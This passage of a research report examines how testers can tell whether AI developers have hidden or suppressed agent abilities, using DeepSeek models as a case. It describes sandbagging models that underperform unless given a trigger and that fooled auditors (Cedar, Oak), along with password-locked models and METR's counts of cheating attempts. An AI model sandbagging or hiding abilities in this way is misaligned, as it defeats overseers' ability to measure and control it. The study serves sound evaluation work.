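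Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns as much reward as one that does what its developer intends. A developer with something to hide can more easily keep its weights private and refuse to allow the measurement, which involves fine-tuning each copy of the model on about 20 million tokens. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers is a poor substitute for fine-tuning, since capable models sometimes recognise the test and choose the answer they predict the tester wants.

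## How developers hold abilities back from a release

Outside testers can look for agent ability, or for traces of agent training, only in models that the developer lets them use. These are often not the developer's best models, and the developer may have weakened them before release. A product's abilities therefore set only a lower limit on what its developer can build. The developer of a weak product might have nothing better, or might be running an excellent agent on its own computers.

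| Way of holding an ability back | What a user sees |
|---|---|
| No tools, or a limit on session length | Advice that the user has to carry out, or a notice that the conversation is too long |
| System instructions | A product that keeps to short tasks, at least in the developer's own app |
| Trained refusals | A message declining the task |
| Removing training data or a skill | Ordinary mistakes |
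| Releasing a smaller or distilled model | A product that is somewhat worse at most things |
| Routing requests to a weaker model | A notice, or only a worse answer |
| Keeping the strongest model internal | Nothing |

### Restrictions around the model

The easiest way for a developer to hold back agent ability is to sell a chat window with no tools, but a tester can add tools in minutes with a forty-line loop. A limit on session length is harder to get around. The tester can ask the model for a summary and paste it into a new session, but each restart loses details, much as AutoGPT lost track of what it had already tried.

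System instructions are text that the developer's software places before every conversation. They might tell the model to answer questions but decline longer jobs. API customers usually write their own, so they may see different behaviour from the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system instructions in its Claude app.

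A trained refusal is easy to see, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The developer may also have a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which the company used in some of its risk tests.

A developer can make one model look like two by routing some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has classifiers, automated checks for subjects such as hacking, biology and the development of leading AI models. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, which at release was Claude Opus 4.8.

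Holding abilities back can have a large effect on a test score. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average, so Anthropic concludes that the public product is no better at hacking than Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 84% and Opus 4.8 scored 78%, so a tester who used only CyberGym could hardly tell which model had done the work.

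Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice naming the model that took over. The API instead blocks the request by default and gives a reason. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. In a long software task, one file about a security flaw could be enough. The tester should record which model wrote each reply, because a run that switches models partway through doesn't measure the abilities of either one.

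At first, when Fable 5 detected work on cutting-edge AI development, Anthropic's software made the model's answers less effective without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a tester whose tasks involve training AI models could have run into it far more often and recorded the weakened results as the model's real ability. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model.

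### Removing a skill from the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on restrictions in its own software. The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

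The cut lowered the solve rate from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement. This is probably because much of the skill comes from general programming. A model that has learned to find and repair bugs already has much of the ability needed to exploit them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work.

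Nobody could have inferred the cut from the released model's score of 81%, which was more than double its predecessor's and close to the 85.7% that Moonshot reported for a rival model from DeepSeek. The 90.5% figure is public only because Moonshot chose to report it.

Anthropic has tried something similar with a model whose weights it keeps private. According to Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, the company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, which was released in April 2026. The model was noticeably better than its predecessor at software engineering.

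Agent ability would probably be harder to remove than hacking knowledge. A developer can easily leave agent trajectories out of the training data, but planning and error recovery also depend on the programming and reasoning abilities that make the product worth buying. Weakening those abilities enough to make the model a poor agent might also make it a poor programmer. If the developer weakened them only slightly, further training or a better scaffold might restore the model's agent ability.

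### Releasing a smaller model, or none

Developers have held back the larger versions of their models for years. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version with 124 million because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news and spam. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Until then, anyone who judged OpenAI by the GPT-2 they could download was testing a smaller model than the one it had announced.

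A developer can also distil its best model into a cheaper one and sell only that. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee expected companies to do this because the large model would cost too much to run for customers and because competitors could distil it themselves. Users would see an ordinary mid-sized product and couldn't tell from it how much stronger the large model was.

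Anthropic held back the whole of Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026 and saw that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic announced its decision on 7 April. It gave a limited number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, access for cybersecurity only. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available, and the company says its safety policy did not require the restriction.

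The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. Even then, Fable 5 routed hacking requests elsewhere. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 69%, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model on general sale before Fable 5.

### How far internal models are ahead

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

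These sources are anonymous, and the report gives no measure of the difference, such as a time horizon. But some of the unreleased models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. The replies that Mills quotes don't dispute the difference. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back.

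The delay between internal use and release is easier to estimate, although the published figures measure different things.

- GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* counts about seven months from the end of pretraining.
- Redwood Research also states that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months.
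- For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forum comment *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* arrives at between two and nine months. It relies on a vague remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about when training took place, and it is unclear which of two versions he meant.
- Mythos Preview reached outside partners six weeks after its first internal use.

Even a developer that releases everything it builds therefore has, for a while, more capable systems internally than it has released. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, and progress inside companies keeps the same pace, a six-week delay corresponds to a horizon 1.3 times as long, a six-month delay to one about three times as long, and a ten-month delay to one about seven times as long. These figures are rough, but they show that ordinary delay alone can produce a large difference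 between internal and released systems.

Redwood Research thinks that competition has made companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them. Mills' report suggests that safety worries may now be delaying releases at the two companies, but no one can yet calculate the length of the delay because the models may never be released.

A company's internal model may also be the same model it released, with fewer restrictions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts it as internal use when staff use a released model with extra abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A company could run its product as an agent in-house while offering customers only a chat window.

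Outsiders have few other ways to learn about internal models. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, call for developers to report on the risks of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so a company might avoid these duties altogether for a system it already relies on. A company could easily present an agent it trained in secret as a research project.

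### Withholding and concealment

A company may keep an agent internal because it fears misuse, because the agent is too expensive to sell, or because it trained the agent in breach of a rule. Customers could get the same product in each case, but what the company tells people differs. Moonshot and Anthropic announced what they had held back and explained why, whereas a company hiding forbidden training would say nothing or give a false account.

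The hidden restriction in Fable 5 falls somewhere in between. Anthropic disclosed it, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and users could not see it working. The protests Goldman describes began within hours of the release and centred on that paragraph, not on answers that people found suspiciously weak. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, the restriction might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

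Whether a developer's motive for holding back an ability matters depends on the rule. If the law forbids agent training, a developer that trained an agent and then held back its agent abilities for safety has still broken the law. Under a scheme like Aguirre's, which classifies systems by what they can do, removing those abilities might be what the law is meant to encourage, provided that users can't easily restore them. An honest developer could also find that its model had learned some agent skills from web data and try to suppress them, so signs of suppression don't prove that a developer secretly trained an agent.

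### What a developer gives up

Holding back agent ability is normally expensive because customers want it and companies compete on it. The first result Moonshot AI discusses in detail in its launch post comes from a test of coding agents, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, GPT-6 Astra 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4%. A developer that made its model a poor agent would do badly in such comparisons and would probably lose many of its highest-paying customers.

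Restrictions also interfere with legitimate work. Because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepts in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its classifiers send some harmless requests to a weaker model. A classifier that detects agent work would probably make more mistakes, since a long conversation about a programming problem can look much like an agent run in which a person pastes in the results.

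A company in an open market is unlikely to hide a good agent for long without a strong reason, because it would lose sales to competitors. This safeguard is weaker under a ban on agents. No company could legally sell one, so a developer that kept its agent secret would not lose sales to honest competitors.

A developer could also still use an agent that it holds back from release. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants suggested that keeping such models internal could speed up a company's own research. A hidden agent could write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next product. The developer would lose most of this benefit only if it stopped using the agent, and no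 test of the released product could confirm that it had stopped.

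## Testing for abilities that have been held back

When a product scores low on agent tasks, the tester has to find out whether it lacks the ability or isn't showing it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference in terms of prompts. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the ability if at least one reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may tell a model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

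By this definition, a tester can prove that a product has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, because some untried prompt might work. Evaluators therefore also use methods other than prompting when they can get the access these require.

### Methods and the access they need

| Method | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and scaffolds | An API | The right prompt may be impossible to guess |
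| Testing a version without refusals or filters | The developer's cooperation | The tester has to trust that it is otherwise the same model |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | May teach the ability instead of revealing it |
| Reinforcement learning | The same, plus a way to score results | Fails if the model almost never succeeds at first |
| Reading or disturbing the model's internal state | The weights | Many false alarms |

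According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, evaluators mostly test for an ability by prompting or scaffolding a "helpful-only" model, or by fine-tuning a model for that ability. A fine-tuning service is a poor substitute for access to the weights because the training runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can read the tester's data, reject it or, in principle, train a different model.

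*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) works out what the EU's code of practice implies for outside evaluators. It treats black-box access as enough only for basic assurance. It concludes that a full risk assessment probably requires developers to provide saved versions of the model, variants of it and its written reasoning. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the serious risks, twice as long as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists the subjects covered in fine-tuning as a useful disclosure, and knowing them would help here more than extra days of testing.

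### Models with a known password

To find out how well these methods work, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a weak one when it doesn't. For each problem x, the training data contain two kinds of example:

(x, weak answer) and (password + x + password, strong answer).

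The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion weights had learned to write programs as badly as a model with 1 billion.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and explaining faults in code, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations in one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

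The failures are more relevant to agents. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, so a tester who has only weaker agents to provide demonstrations will underestimate a very capable product. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model found too few correct solutions for training to reward. A product that almost never finishes a long task would cause the same problem.

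These locks may also have been unusually easy to open, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning. When they locked toy models from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. The researchers did not model a developer that deliberately makes its product resist fine-tuning.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built a tougher password lock. It used circuit breaking to scramble the model's internal processing of chosen material unless the prompt contained the password. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which reuses two models from that study, still describes supervised fine-tuning as a strong method and the most widely adopted one.

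### The auditing games

In those experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the investigators did not know which models were. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify those that were underperforming. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were honest, but two of these had odd habits, such as switching languages, that were meant to attract suspicion.

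At first, the investigators had 160 person-hours and were not allowed to train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar, which was not honest, fit for release.

Cedar was hard to catch because it had learned to match the output probabilities of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Prompting also misled the team, because honest models often gained as much from a new prompt as the underperforming ones did, even when the prompt was unrelated to the task.

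One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small reference model padded with layers that did nothing, so the two were equally capable. The investigators expected more from a model that looked so large, and they found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. A tester who overestimates what a product's declared training should produce can wrongly suspect an honest product in the same way.

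In the second phase, the investigators had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They usually trained each model on a single demonstration of a task by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team concluded with 96% confidence that it had been holding back. The team also cleared one honest model, so it classified two of the five models correctly overall.

The team missed Oak, which is the closest of the five to a secretly trained agent. Oak underperformed only on a hacking contest in which the model uses tools over many steps, and its trigger was the indentation of the tool descriptions. Training on demonstrations from other kinds of task didn't raise its score, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the contest itself. When the researchers did so afterwards, one demonstration raised the score by about 35 points. A tester looking for hidden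 agent ability therefore can't rely on fine-tuning with ordinary questions and answers.

The correct trigger, however, raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so more than half of the gain from the demonstration did not come from the ability that the first team had locked away. Honest models also gained, with one improving by 10 points on a science test and the reference model improving by the same amount on a reasoning test. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

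Taylor and colleagues could not estimate error rates because they had one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from a practice round. They recommend that developers train away possible underperformance instead of trying to detect it. That is good advice for finding out how dangerous a model could be, but it doesn't help someone investigating past training, who needs to know whether the model had the ability before the tester fine-tuned it.

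### Suppressed abilities and missing data

It may be possible to tell a suppressed ability from one the model never had. Research on dangerous knowledge has found that models recover suppressed knowledge faster than they learn material that was not in their training data.

Unlearning is a family of methods that train a finished model to do badly on chosen material while keeping its other abilities. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether such methods remove information or only make it harder to reach. They had models unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained them on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. Learning when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help anyone to date another event, so the retraining could not have taught the remaining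 answers. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies taken on the remaining fifth. For knowledge from pretraining, the researchers could recover at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, though lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions account for some of that. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could bring back almost all of the lost performance.

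In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

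This is probably because fine-tuning is brief compared with pretraining and mostly affects when a model uses an ability. The ability stays in the weights, and a few examples are enough to bring it back into use. But a model that never read the material has to learn each fact from the new data.

The contrast is sometimes smaller. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared unlearning with data filtering on medical knowledge, using models of up to 1.8 billion weights. A model trained with every medical word and phrase removed needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as an unlearned model did, but a model trained without the documents that a classifier had labelled medical needed only 1.5 times as many. Leaving out agent trajectories is more like removing documents, because commands, error messages and repairs remain scattered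 through the developer's other data.

Agent ability also differs in kind from medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Their filtered models could also answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Since agent work depends partly on general programming and reasoning, a product without hidden agent training probably learns it much faster than these models learned biology.

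### Hidden, or quick to learn

Fast improvement under fine-tuning is ambiguous. A model can learn agent skill from little data, as Kimi-Dev and, less clearly, LIMI show, so a product that becomes a good agent after 100 trajectories may already have had the ability or may have learned it during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger raise the same objection to "relearning time" as a test of unlearning. The number of steps alone can't show whether the information was hidden or gone, because there is no reliable baseline for comparison.

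*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as making behaviours already within the model's reach more likely, and creation as adding behaviours that were previously out of reach. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so the tester can't determine whether an ability was elicited or created by choosing one method over the other.

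Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look for the answer in the whole course of learning. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicts each new example, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts unseen ones:

EDL = Σ_i [ℓ_i − L_final].

Here ℓ_i is the loss (−log p) on example i, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on a test set. If the model already has the ability, one or two examples may show it what to do, and the sum stays small. If it has to learn many separate pieces, its loss on new examples stays high, and each example can even become more informative for a time as the model starts to combine the pieces.

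Donoway and colleagues derive these patterns from toy examples, but in experiments on language models, very little training can also be enough to unlock an ability. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information, often from one example, can unlock a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between a model's original and fine-tuned performance.

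An early jump may also come from learning the format. Donoway and colleagues note that a model learns the required form of an answer faster than the substance. Qwen3.5-35B's base model, for example, did far worse in JSON than in a plain format. A few demonstrations in JSON would probably have closed much of that gap, even though nobody had hidden an ability. A tester should therefore teach the format first with trivial tasks, such as listing files, and start measuring once format errors have stopped.

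### The same dose for a reference model

A second model can provide the missing baseline. The tester picks a reference model with no agent training, similar in size and general ability to the suspect product, and trains both on the same trajectories, in the same order and with the same settings. After each round of training, both models attempt the same new tasks.

In the invented example below, the suspect product and the reference model both start at 12%. The last two columns give two possible results for the reference model.

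| Trajectories | Suspect | Reference, if the skill is slow to learn | Reference, if the skill is quick to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 34% | 15% | 31% |
| 30 | 43% | 19% | 41% |
| 100 | 47% | 27% | 46% |
| 300 | 48% | 36% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 45% | 50% |

The suspect's curve is the same in both cases, and it looks alarming by itself. If the reference model learns slowly, the suspect has gained 24 points more by 30 trajectories, and it passes 36% after little more than 10 trajectories, while the reference model needs 300. That would be good evidence that the suspect already had the ability. If the reference model learns quickly, the difference at 30 trajectories is 2 points, and we can't infer anything about the suspect's past from its rapid rise.

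In both cases, the models' scores are nearly the same after 1,000 trajectories. A tester who gave both models a large amount of training and compared only the final scores would miss the effect, so the results after small amounts of training matter most. The pattern that indicates earlier training is also the opposite of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they trained models equally. Nobody had hidden the earlier preparation in their experiments, so the prepared models started higher and gained less.

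With 200 test tasks, the 24-point difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points from the choice of tasks. The total uncertainty is larger because honest models learn at different speeds, as the auditing games showed. The tester therefore needs several reference models, and the result is convincing only if the suspect learns faster than all or nearly all of them. The choice of demonstrations also adds uncertainty. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning one base model on different reasoning datasets can produce very different scores. It proposes reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data, but Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that this could fail for a product that rarely succeeds at the start. Repeating the comparison with trajectories from two or three unrelated sources would be safer.

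The tester should also include a model whose agent abilities someone has trained and then suppressed. If the procedure can't recover that model's known ability, a flat curve for the product under test is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. Even if the procedure does recover it, the product's developer may have made the product unusually hard to fine-tune.

No one has published this comparison for agent ability. The auditing games came closest, but their rules barred the investigators from comparing the five models with each other, and the one reference model was much smaller than the models Cedar and Oak were made from. A regulator could choose better references if it could find recent models without agent training.

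### When the agent is a different model

Fine-tuning can recover only abilities that are in the weights the tester has. A developer could train one copy of a model as an agent and sell a copy it saved before that training. The product would then learn at the same rate as a reference model with no agent training, because it had none either.

A distilled product may be almost as uninformative. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers suppressed an ability in one model and trained new models on its outputs. They then compared how fast the new models and models trained on filtered data relearned the ability. The paper reports that distillation makes the suppression harder to reverse. The new model copies what the old one does, and the old one hardly shows the suppressed ability. The experiments used small models, with at most 500 million weights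 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a commercial product.

To find an agent that a company keeps separate from its product, an investigator would need access to the company's other models, its training records or its staff. Saved versions of the released model would help only if the agent and the product came from the same training run.

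## A trial of the method on DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is a convenient test case for this method. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it released the weights of a chat model, a reasoning model and several models it advertised as agents, and it described much of their training. An analyst can infer each model's training from its abilities alone, then check the inference against DeepSeek's descriptions.

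### DeepSeek-V3, a chat model

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, from February 2025, describes a model that programmed and answered questions well but worked badly on its own. V3 sometimes repeated the same failing action a very large number of times. It invented outputs for functions that had returned none, and sometimes wrongly concluded that it had a solution. It also misread its own score logs because it compared decimals incorrectly.

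V3's performance depended heavily on its scaffold. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but not for V3, so METR switched to a more elaborate one called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan and proposes six commands, three based on the plan and three not. It then rates each command twice, and the software runs the one with the highest average rating. A scaffold like this can get a model out of a loop it would not have escaped by itself, so V3's results with Triframe probably overstate its ability.

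METR also checked whether leaked questions had inflated V3's scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. V3 did about as well on reworded questions, and about 10% better on 18 questions that had never been public, so its general ability seems real. It roughly matched the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, but its time horizon in METR's later data was 18 minutes, compared with Claude's 29. The intervals for the two time horizons overlap, but if V3's is in fact shorter, that is evidence against hidden agent training.

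METR concluded that V3 "seems to not be trained (or post-trained) to be an agent", and that some of its looping resembled a base model's. An analyst using the behaviours ranked earlier would have reached the same conclusion.

The public record fits this verdict. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) states that V3's pretraining data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, though some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it mentions no agent training for V3. But the record is too incomplete to rule out a small amount of agent data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek zero on each of the report's first ten questions, which cover how the company acquired its data and from whom. METR's verdict was also not blind, because DeepSeek had already published a technical report on V3.

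### What reasoning training added

DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, on the same base model as V3 and trained it mainly in reasoning. The table gives METR's June 2025 estimates for both models and their updates.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 18 minutes | 9 to 35 | 3.9 minutes |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | 23 minutes | 11 to 42 | 5.3 minutes |
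| R1 (January 2025) | 27 minutes | 14 to 51 | 4.3 minutes |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 | 3.8 minutes |

METR's earlier reports give higher figures. The February report put V3's horizon at about 30 minutes, on 83 tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March, gives slightly under 33 minutes for V3 and slightly over 35 for R1, on 76 tasks. The June estimates used 131 longer tasks and a set of very short ones. An analyst who compared V3's June figure with R1's March figure would have found a doubling, but it would have come mostly from the choice of tasks, since V3's weights had not changed.

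On the June tasks, R1's 50% horizon is about one and a half times V3's. The horizon of V3-0324, an updated chat model, is about halfway between the two. The 80% horizons show no clear benefit from reasoning training. METR ran the two chat models at temperature zero and the two reasoning models at 0.6. The added randomness at the higher temperature may have helped the reasoning models escape loops, so even the small difference in the 50% horizons may not come entirely from training.

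R1 scored 30 percentage points higher than V3 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems. METR found it striking that R1 was so little better than V3 as an agent, because the difference between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was much larger. In the June data, GPT-4o has a horizon of 9 minutes and o1-preview has one of 22 minutes.

R1's behaviour also looked like that of a model without agent training. In its reasoning, it sometimes called a tool and made up the result. It sometimes returned several commands, or none, when instructed to return exactly one. It recovered poorly from mistakes and failed to debug its own code over several attempts. METR's scaffold may have contributed to this, because it removed R1's earlier reasoning from the record R1 read at each step. Removing the reasoning improved results on METR's development tasks, but could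 have made it harder for R1 to work out why a previous repair had failed.

From this evidence, an analyst would conclude that R1 had a lot of reasoning training and little or no agent training. Guo and colleagues confirm most of this. Their reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 17,000 programming-contest problems. They also say that R1 cannot use tools, and that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because checking the results took too long.

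The list also includes 8,000 real bugs from GitHub, each with a description, the faulty code and tests to check the fix. Since R1 could not use tools, it presumably wrote each fix in a single reply. Despite this training, R1 was bad at fixing its own work over several turns. That agrees with the results from Kimi-Dev, where similar training mainly improved the first attempt.

Comparing the model's score in a fixed workflow with its score as an agent, as Kimi-Dev suggested, also gives the right answer here. R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the Agentless workflow, according to NVIDIA's copy of DeepSeek's model card for R1-0528. It solved 25.4% as an agent in tests by NIST, the US standards institute.

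### The ambiguous update to R1

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models, as it announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The table shows some of the results, as given in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
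| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3% | 73.3% | 77.6% |

The largest rise in agent scores came with R1-0528, which DeepSeek presented mainly as an improvement in reasoning. An analyst with only these figures might have suspected hidden agent training in R1-0528 sooner than in V3.1, the model whose agent training DeepSeek announced.

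Training in single function calls is a plausible innocent explanation for the higher agent scores. The Decoder reports that the update also expanded support for function calling, which R1 had lacked. If many of R1's failures came from badly formed commands, such training could have raised its scores without teaching it to plan. The horizon METR measured rose only from 27 to 31 minutes, which fits this explanation. R1-0528 also still did better in the fixed workflow, where it solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

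DeepSeek may also have started training on agent work by then. Guo and colleagues had written that a reinforcement learning environment for tool use would not be hard to build, and that they expected the next version to deal with the problem. The public record doesn't show whether R1-0528 had such training, so nobody can check a verdict on it.

Attempts to cheat on the test tasks don't help to determine whether the models had hidden agent training. Among 1,048 runs for each model, METR found 15 attempts by R1-0528, 2 by R1 and 10 by V3. V3's count makes it hard to attribute the difference between R1-0528 and R1 to reinforcement learning on tasks with graders.

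### The jump in DeepSeek-V3.1

In August 2025, DeepSeek announced V3.1 as its "first step toward the agent era" and said it had post-trained the model for tool use and multi-step agent tasks. The model has a thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. DeepSeek's model card compares each mode with an earlier model.

| Test | V3-0324 | V3.1, non-thinking | R1-0528 | V3.1, thinking |
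|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, as an agent | 45.4% | 66.0% | 44.6% | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, as an agent | 29.3% | 54.5% | 30.5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 13.3% | 31.3% | 5.7% | – |
| BrowseComp (web research) | – | – | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.0% | 56.4% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3% | 49.8% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 68.4% | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |

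Compared with R1-0528, V3.1 looks like a clear case of agent training. Scores rose from 44.6% to 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, from 5.7% to 31.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9% to 30.0% on BrowseComp, while scores in mathematics and science moved by less than a point.

That comparison mixes the two modes, however. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench scores come from the non-thinking mode, and the flat mathematics and science scores come from the thinking mode. V3-0324 is the fairer predecessor for the software tests. The agent gains over it are still large, at 21 points on SWE-bench Verified and 18 on Terminal-Bench. But scores also rose by 13 points on LiveCodeBench and by more than 6 on GPQA, so one would have expected some improvement from V3.1's ordinary abilities.

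The same card suggests that the predicted improvement would have been small. After DeepSeek's reasoning training, R1-0528 scored 30 points higher than V3-0324 on LiveCodeBench (contest programming) and 36 points higher on AIME 2025 (mathematics), but the two were almost equal as agents on SWE-bench Verified, and R1-0528 did worse on Terminal-Bench. A further 13-point gain on LiveCodeBench is therefore a poor explanation for a 21-point gain on SWE-bench.

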